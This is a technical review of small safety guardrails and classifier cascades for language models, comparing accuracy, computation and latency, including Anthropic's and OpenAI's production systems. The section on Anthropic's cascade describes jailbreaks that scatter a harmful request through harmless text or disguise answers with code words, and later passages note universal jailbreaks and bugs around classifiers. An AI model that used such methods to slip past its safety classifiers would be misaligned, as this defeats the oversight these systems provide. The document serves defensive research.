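*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) trains encoders of three sizes to classify prompts and mark the words that explain each classification. The table gives F1 scores for the paper's guard, LEG, trained only on AEGIS2.0. The other two test sets were not part of its training data. AegisGuard, a much larger guard, was also trained on AEGIS2.0.

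| Guard | Parameters | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEG | 22 million | 84.2 | 69.7 | 56.6 |
| LEG | 86 million | 86.6 | 75.6 | 67.6 |
| LEG | 304 million | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
| AegisGuard | 8 billion | 86.8 | 82.1 | – |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22 million | 7.7 | 32.9 | 32.1 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 86 million | 8.5 | 41.2 | 34.2 |

The smallest LEG was only 3 points behind the largest on familiar data, but 9 and 13 points behind on unfamiliar data. The largest LEG scored slightly higher than AegisGuard on the dataset both had trained on, but 3 points lower on WildGuardMix.

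Suitable training data can matter more than size. The 22-million-parameter LEG scored 83.3 on that test when trained on WildGuardMix, higher than the 79.0 scored by the 304-million-parameter version trained on AEGIS2.0. A company with labelled examples of its own traffic may therefore do well with a very small guard.

Llama Prompt Guard 2 scored poorly because Meta built it for a narrower purpose, detecting prompts that try to override a model's instructions. A blunt request for how to make a bomb is harmful but doesn't try to override anything. These scores show that Prompt Guard can't replace a general harm classifier, but they don't measure how well it detects override attempts.

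The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* allows a comparison of sizes within one family. The table shows the average F1 of Qwen3Guard-Gen on complete texts.

| Test sets | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English answers | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| English prompts | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| Chinese prompts | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Multilingual answers | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |
| Multilingual prompts | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |

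In English, the smallest model scores within 2 points of one 13 times its size. The gap is 10 points on multilingual prompts and almost 13 on Arabic prompts in strict mode. A small guard that looks adequate in English tests could therefore perform much worse in other languages.

These averages are slightly inflated because they use the better of the strict and loose modes' scores on each test, while an operator has to choose one mode. In strict mode throughout, the smallest and largest models would average 84.7 and 86.2 on English prompts, which hardly changes the gap between them.

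A larger guard isn't always better. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on examples based on more than 150 real policies, in areas such as finance, law and education. IBM's Granite Guardian averaged an F1 of 77.4 with 3 billion parameters and 74.9 with 5 billion. Llama Guard 3 also averaged higher with 1 billion parameters (48.5) than with 8 billion (42.3), because the larger version flagged too little in several areas. The Granite comparison is better evidence, because half the examples were harmful and flagging at random would have scored about 50, more than either version of Llama Guard 3.

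### Training a small model to do well

Distillation can improve a small model by training it on the outputs of a larger one. The larger model, called the teacher, gives each training text a probability of being harmful. The small model, called the student, trains on these probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. The teacher might give a blatant threat 0.99 and a dark joke 0.6. With yes-or-no labels, both might count as harmful, and the student would not learn that the joke was borderline.

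Qwen's researchers used a larger model mainly to correct labels. They split their data in two, trained models on one half and used them to relabel the other, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the teacher. This raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen's average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the mode and whether it judged prompts or answers.

Larger models also write training examples, known as synthetic data. For Qwen3Guard, they wrote harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not treat "make" as a warning sign. Harmful answers came from models without safety training, because safety-trained models rarely write them.

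Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) used synthetic data to train a 300-million-parameter guard for prompts in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. Adding a million generated prompts raised its F1 on all four test sets, for example from 82.9 to 85.5 on WildGuard. The guard scored higher than the best earlier system on WildGuard and HarmBench, but lower on ToxicChat and much lower on OpenAI's moderation test (64.7 against 81.4). HarmBench has no harmless prompts, so the score there doesn't measure false alarms.

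Filtering the generated prompts helped more than adding more of them. Training on 100,000 generated prompts raised F1 on ToxicChat from 49.2 to 58.9, but training on a million raised it only to 55.4. When the researchers kept only generated prompts that closely resembled real ones from ToxicChat, F1 rose to 77. Because this filter matched the training data to the test, the gain might be smaller on other traffic.

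They also tried rewarding the model that wrote the prompts for fooling the guard. It soon began writing harmful prompts when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. The guard's answers counted as errors only because these prompts were mislabeled. After two rounds, F1 on ToxicChat was 47.0, compared with 68.6 before the researchers added any of these hard examples.

Ilin and colleagues chose a 300-million-parameter model after it outscored a 7-billion-parameter one trained the same way, 79.3 to 73.5 on WildGuard, but both scored below 24 on ToxicChat. The training settings may have suited neither model, or suited the larger one less, so this is weak evidence that size doesn't matter.

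To train the guard model LEG, Islam and Surdeanu needed labels for the words that made a prompt harmful. They asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe, so one of the two questions always had a false premise. They used the answers only if the model rejected the false premise and accepted the true one, and kept only the words that both answers named. Training the largest LEG with these labels and a new loss function raised its F1 on ToxicChat from 61.2 to 70.0, while its score on AEGIS2.0 barely changed. Learning which words matter seems to have helped the guard with unfamiliar prompts.

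Small encoders can also cope with limited or flawed data. When Na trained LeanGuard on a quarter of its data, F1 fell by less than 2 points. Flipping 30% of the training labels at random lowered it by about 2.5 points. Real labelling errors may do more harm, because people and models tend to make the same mistakes on similar texts.

### Does a guard need to reason?

Some generative guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. GuardReasoner, for example, comes in sizes from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning makes a guard much slower, so it matters whether the guard also becomes more accurate.

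Earlier comparisons could not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning guards also differed from other guards in size, base model or training data. Na trained two copies of a base model on GuardReasoner's 127,465 examples, each of which has labels and a written chain of reasoning. One copy was trained to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other to write only the verdict. Both copies used the same training schedule, and Na repeated each run three times. F1 here is the average over harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals.

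| Base model | Parameters | With reasoning | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 0.22 billion | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 0.395 billion | – | 82.90 |

For Llama, the difference between scores with and without reasoning is well within the variation between runs. The released 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which had further training, scored 82.05. Even if reasoning accounts for that whole gain, it adds only about 0.6 points. Reasoning hurt T5 badly, but Na gives this result less weight because it may reflect how that model generates text. LeanGuard's higher score shows that a small encoder can be good enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because ModernBERT is a newer and different kind of model.

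Na suggests that the guard's verdict is usually settled before it writes any reasoning. Generating the reasoning again changed the verdict for only 5% of inputs. A probe on the guard's activations also gave about the same probability of harm, 0.67, early in the reasoning and at the verdict. The probe result is the better evidence, because a guard could also reach the same verdict every time if its reasoning reliably corrected an initial error.

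Operators who can tolerate few false alarms may care more about results at a strict threshold. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught only 44.8% of harmful ones, and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na attributes the gap to the reasoning guard's scores clustering near 0 and 1. For example, if it gave 30 of 1,000 harmless texts a score of 0.999, the same as most harmful texts, no threshold could flag only 10 of the harmless texts without missing most of the harmful ones. The two guards are again different kinds of model, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

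Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard. The estimate assumes that the reasoning guard rereads the whole text for every token it writes, which caching avoids. With caching, a 1.24-billion-parameter reasoning guard that reads 300 tokens and writes 100 needs only about four times LeanGuard's computation. The difference in delay is larger, because the reasoning guard has to write its 100 tokens one after another.

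The best case for reasoning comes from *RealGuard* (2026), which describes a guard trained to reason in its activations instead of in written text (latent reasoning). The 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.8 on requests, compared with 81.0 for GuardReasoner, and took about a fourteenth of the time. Its average score across requests, answers and refusals was the highest in the comparison. But two sizes of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which does not write out reasoning, scored higher on requests. None of these comparisons removes only the latent reasoning, so its contribution is unclear.

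Na acknowledges that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to help much. A linear boundary on LeanGuard's activations already separates most harmful texts from harmless ones. Reasoning should help more where a policy combines several conditions or the guard has to look something up. It also gives a human reviewer an explanation to check, though that explanation may not be what caused the verdict. For a check that must finish in a fraction of a second, the evidence favours a guard that gives its verdict without reasoning first.

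### Stopping at an early layer

A guard can also save time by using fewer of its layers. With early exit, the developer attaches a small classifier to some of the intermediate layers. If p<sub>l</sub>(k) is the probability that the classifier at layer l gives to label k, its confidence is

C<sub>l</sub> = max<sub>k</sub> p<sub>l</sub>(k).

The guard stops at the first exit where C<sub>l</sub> passes a threshold λ and gives that exit's verdict. With λ = 0.9, the guard would stop at layer 8 if the classifier there rated a text 93% likely to be harmless, but would continue to the next exit if it rated the text 70% likely to be harmless.

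If a share q<sub>i</sub> of texts leaves at exit i, and reaching that exit costs c<sub>i</sub>, the expected cost per text is Σ q<sub>i</sub> · c<sub>i</sub>. Suppose a 28-layer guard has exits after layers 8 and 16:

| Where the text leaves | Share, λ = 0.9 | Share, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 60% | 20% |
| Layer 16 | 25% | 20% |
| Layer 28 | 15% | 60% |
| Average layers used | 13.0 | 21.6 |

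The lower threshold saves 54% of the layers and the higher one 23%, not counting the small amount of computation the exit classifiers add. The higher threshold should produce fewer wrong verdicts. Texts that reach layer 28 take slightly longer than they would without exits, so early exit reduces the average delay but not the longest. A product that holds back text until the verdict arrives still has to allow time for all 28 layers.

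Developers can choose the exits and the stopping signal in several ways. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) applies the model's existing output weights at each layer and uses only the probabilities of the allowed labels, which for a generative guard could be "safe" and "unsafe". *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) trains a separate classifier to predict whether a layer's top choice matches the final layer's. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) estimates how reliable the confidence scores are, since a classifier can be confident and wrong.

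Confident mistakes are a particular problem for safety because people disguise harmful requests as ordinary ones, and the early layers may be the least able to tell the difference. The guard could then pass a harmful request as safe before reaching a layer that would have detected it. An operator could allow early exits only for unsafe verdicts, but this would save very little computation because most traffic is harmless and would still use every layer.

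Early exit also conflicts with the caching that makes streaming guards efficient. If the guard stops at layer 8 for token 100, layers 9 to 28 have no stored results for that token. If it then runs all 28 layers for token 101, it has to compute or approximate the missing results. This problem doesn't arise when the guard reads a prompt or a chunk only once.

### Cutting the upper layers off

Truncation is simpler. The developer attaches a classifier to one chosen layer and deletes all the layers above it. Every text then passes through the same number of layers, so the longest delay falls along with the average, and caching works as usual. *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (2024) takes this approach with a simple classifier on an intermediate layer, and found that different layers suit different tasks.

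Jiao and Anderson studied how much depth a guard needs to judge the actions of AI agents, such as sending messages or making payments. Their guard, TACIT, feeds a record of the agent's actions to a separate 36-layer language model and classifies that model's activations. A linear probe scored highest at layer 22, with 80.9 compared with 79.0 at the last layer. The last layers prepare the model to choose its next word, which may make information about harm harder to read. The full version of TACIT, which combines several layers, scored 86.2 with all the layers and 85.3, or about 99% of that, with only layers up to 22.

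Deleting the top 14 layers should cut the model's computation by about 39%, though the researchers calculated this figure rather than measuring it. The method is truncation, since every record stops at the same layer, although the researchers call it early exit. The scores come from held-out test examples in benchmarks that TACIT had trained on. When the researchers left each benchmark out of training entirely, the full version's average fell to 65.7, so it is important to know how truncation affects unfamiliar inputs.

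Guard models with true early exits appear to be rare. The most detailed comparison of early exit and truncation in a small classifier is *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026), which studies Laya, a 421-million-parameter model for jobs such as routing support tickets and judging sentiment. Laya isn't a safety model, but the results are still relevant to guards because it uses the same 28-layer encoder as LeanGuard.

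The experiment measured how often a shortened version of Laya gave a different answer from the full version. It used familiar items, which resembled Laya's training data, and 800 unfamiliar questions from public tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Layers, familiar | Changed | Layers, unfamiliar | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 layers deleted | 24 | 0.5% | 24 | 3.8% |
| Top 6 layers deleted | 22 | 0.9% | 22 | 9.1% |
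| Top 8 layers deleted | 20 | 2.5% | 20 | 24.2% |
| Exits at every layer from 14 to 27 | 22.8 | 0.7% | 27.0 | 0.0% |
| One exit at layer 20, rescaled | 20.4 | 0.8% | 26.3 | 0.0% |

Khan and Tiwari set the exit thresholds so that no more than 1% of decisions on familiar items would change. Under that limit, the version with many exits used more layers than a model with six layers deleted. The version with a single exit did better after they rescaled its probabilities, but it used only 1.6 fewer layers than the cut-down model. On unfamiliar items, both versions sent almost everything through nearly the full model, which kept the decisions the same but saved few layers.

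The savings were small because confidence at the exit only weakly predicted whether the full model would keep the decision. On familiar items, the AUC for this prediction was 64%, where guessing gives 50%. Laya's exits also reused a classifier trained only for the last layer, so a guard with exits trained for their own layers might do better.

Deleting eight layers changed 194 of Laya's answers to the unfamiliar questions but barely changed the number it got right. Of those 194, the full model had answered 53 correctly and the shortened one answered 57 correctly. Laya was poor at these questions to begin with, so many of its answers were close to guesses. For a guard, the equivalent would be borderline texts, where a shortened version might apply a noticeably different policy with similar overall accuracy.

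Truncation can also distort the scores that an operator's threshold depends on. With six layers deleted, Laya usually chose the same answer but with much lower confidence, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. The researchers fixed most of this by dividing the model's raw scores by a single number, called a temperature, chosen to match the full model's probabilities. This required no labelled data and reduced the gap to 3.6%. At a typical temperature of 0.24, a 62% estimated chance of harm from a two-label guard would become 89%. An operator who truncated a guard and kept the old threshold without this correction could miss much of the harm it used to catch.

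Removing more layers requires retraining. Deleting 12 layers changed 44% of Laya's decisions on familiar questions. Distillation from the full model reduced this to 8.6%, and training on ordinary labels reduced it to 9.7%. On unfamiliar questions, 45% of decisions still differed after distillation. The number of layers that can be safely removed also varies between models. Deleting six layers changed 3.7% of Laya's decisions across all items, but 21.4% of decisions by a similar 22-layer model.

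If memory is the constraint, as on a phone, rounding each weight to fewer bits works better than deleting layers. At a stored size of 600 megabytes, rounding the weights changed 1.5% of Laya's decisions, while deleting layers changed 11.9%. But a standard 8-bit conversion for ordinary processors, which also rounds the activations, changed 30% of decisions. Leaving one group of weight matrices at full precision cut that to 2.9%.

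## When does a cheap first check followed by a slower second check pay off?

Anthropic's probe and the larger classifier behind it form a cascade, in which the probe runs on all the traffic and the classifier, which needs more computation, runs only on what the probe flags. Engineers call passing an item to the second check escalation. A flag leads to some extra computation and perhaps a short wait, but not to a refusal by itself. Anthropic compares escalation to referring a request to a manager.

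### What a cascade costs and what it misses

Suppose the first check costs c<sub>1</sub> per answer, the second costs c<sub>2</sub>, and the first check escalates a share e of all answers. Then

average cost = c<sub>1</sub> + e · c<sub>2</sub>.

The formula applies to computation, and to delay if the product waits for both checks. If the first check takes 5 milliseconds, the second takes 300 and the first escalates 5% of answers, the average delay is 5 + 0.05 × 300 = 20 milliseconds, compared with 300 milliseconds if every answer went straight to the second check.

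A cascade uses less compute than the second check alone whenever c<sub>1</sub> is below (1 − e) · c<sub>2</sub>. If the first check escalates 5% of answers, it only has to use less than 95% as much compute as the second, so almost any small classifier saves some compute, though the amount varies widely. If the first check uses a third as much compute as the second and escalates 10% of answers, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as the second check alone. The first check accounts for about 77% of that, so a faster second check would barely help. If the first check uses almost no extra compute, as with a probe, the cascade uses roughly e times as much as the second check alone.

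Accuracy is a harder test, because the second check never sees what the first one lets through:

overall recall = first check's recall × share of escalated harmful answers that the second check confirms.

If the first check catches 90% of harmful answers and the second confirms 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Even a perfect second check would raise that only to 90%. An operator who wants higher recall has to lower the first check's threshold and send more answers to the second, which uses more computation and makes more users wait.

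False alarm rates multiply in the same way, so the first check can use a low threshold. If it flags 5% of harmless answers and the second check wrongly confirms 2% of those, the product blocks 0.1% of harmless answers. But an operator can't estimate that 2% from the second check's results on ordinary traffic, because the first check flags the harmless answers that look most harmful, and the second check is likely to make more mistakes on them.

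### Why the slowest cases matter

In the running example, 95% of answers wait 5 milliseconds and the other 5% wait 305, so no user experiences the average wait of 20 milliseconds. Nobody would notice a 20-millisecond wait, which is the time the generating model takes to write one token.

| Share escalated | Average delay | Chance that a 20-answer conversation has at least one 305 ms wait |
|---|---|---|
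| 1% | 8 ms | 18% |
| 5% | 20 ms | 64% |
| 10% | 35 ms | 88% |
| 30% | 95 ms | 99.9% |

Operators often require 99% of requests to finish within a time limit, as MLPerf does. If 5% of answers are escalated, the slowest 1% are all escalated, and the cascade takes 5 milliseconds longer on them than running the second check on everything would. To meet the limit, the operator has to escalate less than 1% of answers or use a second check that is fast enough on its own.

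The last column assumes that escalations are independent, but they probably cluster. A biology student might trigger several in one conversation, while most users never trigger any. Escalations can also cluster in time, such as when a news story prompts thousands of people to ask about the same virus. The load on the second check's hardware may then rise far above average, and escalated answers will queue.

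### Anthropic's production cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the fullest account of a production cascade. Anthropic built the cascade to replace its 2025 system, which checked prompts and answers separately. Further testing of the older system exposed two kinds of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards). Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and have the model reassemble them. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, for example with code words, so that it looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt.

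Such disguises make the model less capable. Two of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The researchers concluded that attackers could probably find others that weaken the model less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation. It judges the prompt first, then reads the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, caching the prompt to avoid rereading it. It can compare a code word with the prompt that introduced it, and it can recognise a request scattered in pieces once the model starts putting them together. It used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model read the answers.

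The researchers then tried two cascades to reduce the compute needed. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as useful if its score for detail was at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards.

| System | Computation (older system = 100) | Escalated | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refused in production |
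|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | – | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | – | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | About 10% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, but cascading accounts for only part of the reduction. A newer, better-optimised exchange classifier already needed only a third as much on its own. Putting a classifier a third of its size in front cut computation by another factor of 1.8, and replacing that small classifier with a probe cut it by a further factor of 8. The computation formula predicts the last step well, giving a factor of 7.8 (0.43 / 0.055). The final cascade needs about a fourteenth of the computation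 of running the same exchange classifier on everything. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4, while the 2025 system added 23.7%.

### Combining the two scores

The probe, trained with the smoothing and weighting described earlier, scores every exchange while the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

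z<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 · z<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 · z<sub>classifier</sub>.

Suppose the system blocks an exchange when the combined score is above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the answer goes through. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier still gives −3, the combined score is 0.85 and the system blocks the exchange. A low classifier score can therefore outweigh a moderately high probe score, but not a very high one. The probe's score remains useful alongside the classifier's because the two tend to make different mistakes. In offline tests, the researchers chose the weights using the same attacks they measured performance on, which slightly overstates how well the combination works, but equal weights did almost as well.

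For a month starting December 1, 2025, Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic without acting on it. The system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system. The cascade doesn't explain most of that drop, because the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic when Anthropic rebuilt it for comparison. The two exchange-classifier systems without a probe also refused slightly less than the final system.

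The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, or about 110 exchanges for every one the system flagged. If users have to wait for the second check, more than 99% of those waits will be for answers the system then lets through.

### What the red-teaming can show

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, for bounties of up to $35,000. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. No attack got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail.

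This was the lowest rate of the four systems, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the rate of the cascade without a probe, the average would be 1.7 and the chance about 48%. The result therefore doesn't show that the probe made the system more robust, but it suggests that the system could use an eighth of the computation without becoming much easier to break.

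The evidence for reading the whole exchange is somewhat better. The three systems that did so had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate. But the campaigns tested systems on different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through.

A bounty programme can also miss attacks that other people find. No participant found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions against the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The researchers also found that software bugs around the classifiers could work as jailbreaks. A cascade gives developers more connections to test, because it fails if a flag from the first check doesn't reach the second.

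### A second check that removes false alarms

In *PGuard*, Lin and colleagues tested their probe-based system as the first stage of a cascade, followed by YuFeng-XGuard, a separate guard model that writes out its reasoning. They measured precision and recall on answers to jailbreak prompts, and wrongful blocking on answers to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

| System | Precision | Recall | Harmless answers blocked |
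|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard | 95.0% | 86.4% | 0.215% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 90.5% | 86.4% | 0.144% |
| PGuard, then YuFeng-XGuard | 100% | 86.4% | 0.056% |

Recall didn't change because YuFeng-XGuard could only review answers that PGuard had flagged. Lin and colleagues point out that this limits recall in any cascade, but it made no difference in this test. YuFeng-XGuard confirmed every harmful answer that PGuard caught and caught the same number on its own, so the two must have missed the same ones. Lowering PGuard's threshold would have sent more answers to YuFeng-XGuard without catching any more of the harmful ones.

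The rise in precision from 95% to 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may come from removing a single false alarm. The percentages fit a test with only 22 harmful answers, in which PGuard caught 19 and raised one false alarm.

The Alpaca result is more informative. The cascade blocked 16 answers, or 0.056%, which implies a set of roughly 28,600. PGuard alone would have blocked about 61, so the second check cleared about three-quarters of PGuard's false alarms. The second check wrongly confirmed the other 26%, although it flagged only 0.144% of all Alpaca answers. An operator who assumed it would be as accurate on escalated answers as on ordinary ones would have expected almost no false alarms to remain.

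PGuard escalated only 0.215% of these answers to the slower model. It would save fewer calls on traffic with more borderline requests. Lin and colleagues put the escalation rate for Google's Gemini probes at under 10%, closer to Anthropic's rate.

### OpenAI's two-stage systems

In July 2026, OpenAI introduced a cascade that can pause a response mid-stream. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company uses "activation classifiers", which read a model's internal activations, to monitor the family's two larger models, Sol and Terra, in higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check assesses whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the answer or resumes the stream. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the more capable model that followed in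 September.

A broader cascade scans all conversations. Its first stage checks only whether the text concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and its second stage is a reasoning model that applies OpenAI's detailed policy. Filtering by topic is easier than classifying harm because the filter doesn't have to distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone making a weapon, but it escalates the researcher's conversations too. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm, so it should escalate fewer legitimate scientific conversations, but it can miss attacks in more ways.

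OpenAI runs more than one topic classifier and escalates a message if any of them flags it, which raises the maximum recall the full system can reach. Two classifiers that each catch 90% of relevant messages would together catch 99% if their mistakes were independent, though they would also escalate more harmless messages.

On deliberately difficult test cases for GPT-5.6, the whole system had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. Checking both prompts and answers helped, since in biology the system caught 87.7% of cases from prompts alone and 89.7% from answers alone. These figures cover both stages together, so they don't show which stage missed the remaining fifth of the cybersecurity cases.

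The system obstructed attacks. With blocking off, one universal jailbreak (an attack that works on many different requests) let the model complete 83% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking on, the model completed 10%, and OpenAI reduced that to 0% by adding defences after finding the attack.

But the UK AI Security Institute found other universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The institute's testers could see the classifiers' decisions and the second stage's reasoning, which real attackers can't. This makes the result hard to compare with Anthropic's bounty programme, which also covered different subjects.

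### What happens to the stream in the meantime

A product can pause the stream during the second check, let it continue, or hold back enough text from the start to cover the checking time. These are the consequences if the second check takes 300 milliseconds and the model writes a token every 20:

| Choice | Harmless answer that the first check escalates | Harmful answer that the first check escalates | All other answers |
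|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Freezes for 0.3 seconds | Shows no more text | No delay |
| Continue | No delay | Shows about 15 more tokens | No delay |
| Hold back 15 tokens | Starts 0.3 seconds late | Stops before the flagged token appears | Start 0.3 seconds late |

Pausing the stream becomes more attractive when the second check is slower. If a reasoning model takes 2 seconds, continuing to stream during the check would expose about 100 more tokens, and holding text back would delay every answer by 2 seconds. Pausing would delay only the escalated answers. However, it can't retract what the user has already seen, so the first check still has to detect the harm early.

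Pausing the display for a slower second check doesn't have to make the answer finish later, because the model can keep generating text while the product withholds it. If the model generates 50 tokens a second, 15 tokens are ready to appear at once after a 300-millisecond pause. A product that displays text more slowly than the model generates it can avoid a visible pause. If it shows 25 tokens a second, it has 25 unseen tokens in reserve after one second, enough to keep the display moving through a one-second check.

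Lin and colleagues let the operator choose whether to report a flag, interrupt the answer or steer it in another direction. OpenAI pauses the stream for potentially harmful answers. Its monitor for AI agents acting outside their instructions instead runs alongside the agent's work and can pause that work after finding a serious problem. OpenAI warns that harmful actions may happen before the monitor intervenes.

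The operator must also decide what to do if the second check fails or takes too long. Releasing the text gives attackers a reason to overload the check, while blocking it means users are refused because of a technical fault. For a voice product, a reasonable compromise might be a short time limit followed by a safe fallback reply.

Even when the checks work as intended, some legitimate users will notice them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the model's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

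## How much delay do guardrails add when it is measured?

Researchers use the word "latency" for several different quantities, and a guardrail can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | What it counts | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time per call | The time to check one complete text | The product waits for the verdict |
| Time per decision | The time a streaming classifier takes to judge the newest token | It exceeds the generating model's time per token |
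| Added time to first token | How much later the answer starts | Any live product, especially a voice product |
| Added time per output token | How much more slowly the answer appears | The generating model is already slow |
| Lost throughput | How many fewer answers the same hardware can produce | The operator's hardware is busy |
| Tokens before detection | How much the generating model has written by the time of the flag | The answer is harmful |

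Kumar and colleagues define a guardrail's latency as the average time it adds compared with running the same model without one. This measure comes closest to the delay a user experiences, but many published figures cover only the guard's own running time.

A guard's running time adds delay only if something has to wait for it. If a product spends 60 milliseconds checking the prompt before passing it to the generating model, the answer starts 60 milliseconds late. The product could instead start the check and the model at the same time and withhold the answer until the verdict arrives. The check then adds no delay, provided the model takes at least 60 milliseconds to produce its first token. This wastes some computation on prompts that fail the check, and it doesn't suit an agent that might act before the verdict arrives.

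As with cascades, the average delay can be low even when some checks are slow, so some studies also report percentiles. Suppose 85 of 100 checks take 20 milliseconds and the other 15 take 60. The mean is 26 milliseconds. Half the checks finish within 20 milliseconds (the median), and 90% finish within 60 (the 90th percentile). Most long conversations will include at least one slow check, so a developer should plan around the 90th percentile or higher.

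### Published measurements

| Source | What was timed | Result | Hardware and load | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kavumba and colleagues | One StreamGuard verdict on one new token | 2.4–9.5 ms on average | One H100 GPU | At least 1,024 tokens already processed |
| Islam and Surdeanu | LEG, one complete prompt | 7.8–14.6 ms on average | One H100, one prompt at a time | WildGuardMix prompts |
| Islam and Surdeanu, citing another paper | Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters), one input | 58.9 ms | H100 | – |
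| Pal and colleagues | Uber's guard, one call without network time | Median 19–25 ms, 90th percentile 57–61 ms | One accelerator, 5–50 requests per second | Up to 4,096 tokens, mostly cached |
| *PGuard* | Slowdown of the generating model | Up to 3.56% more time to first token, up to 3.07% more per output token | One to four L20Z GPUs, 8 requests at once | 2,048–8,192 tokens, with 512-token answers |

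The figures for StreamGuard and LEG are similar but cover very different amounts of work. LEG's smallest version processes a whole prompt in 7.8 milliseconds, while the largest StreamGuard model takes 9.5 milliseconds to process one token, using stored results for all the earlier ones. Checking a 300-token answer therefore takes 2.85 seconds of GPU time, although this work overlaps with generating the answer.

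Timings are safer to compare when they come from the same experiment. Islam and Surdeanu timed LEG and Llama Prompt Guard 2 in the same way, and the two sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2 took 9.2 and 9.5 milliseconds. They took the figures for Llama Guard 3 and some other models from other papers, and considered the comparison fair because those papers also used an H100. But timings also depend on the software, the length of the texts and the number of texts processed together.

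The borrowed figure for GuardReasoner, 27 to 36 milliseconds per input, is hard to believe as a measure of delay because GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Kavumba and colleagues measured 3.2 milliseconds per token for a 1-billion-parameter guard on an H100, so even 100 tokens of reasoning should take about 320 milliseconds. The borrowed figure is probably the time for a large batch divided by the number of inputs, which measures throughput. If so, LEG's advantage in delay is much larger than the roughly threefold difference Islam and Surdeanu report.

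Parameter count alone is a poor guide to speed. The versions of LEG with 22 and 86 million parameters, which have 12 layers each, took 7.8 and 8.3 milliseconds. The 304-million version, which has 24 layers, took 14.6. The StreamGuard model built on Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters was slower than the one built on Llama 3 with 1 billion (4.3 milliseconds versus 3.2), probably because it has more layers. A GPU must process layers in order, and each one adds some fixed delay however little arithmetic it involves. For short texts, removing layers should therefore save more time than making each layer narrower.

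### Can the guard keep up?

Kavumba and colleagues divide a guard's time per decision by the generating model's time per token. A ratio below 1 means the guard finishes judging one token before the next appears. Their seven guards had ratios of 0.24 to 0.97 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 0.02 to 0.10 with the 70-billion-parameter version, so on average every guard kept up with both models.

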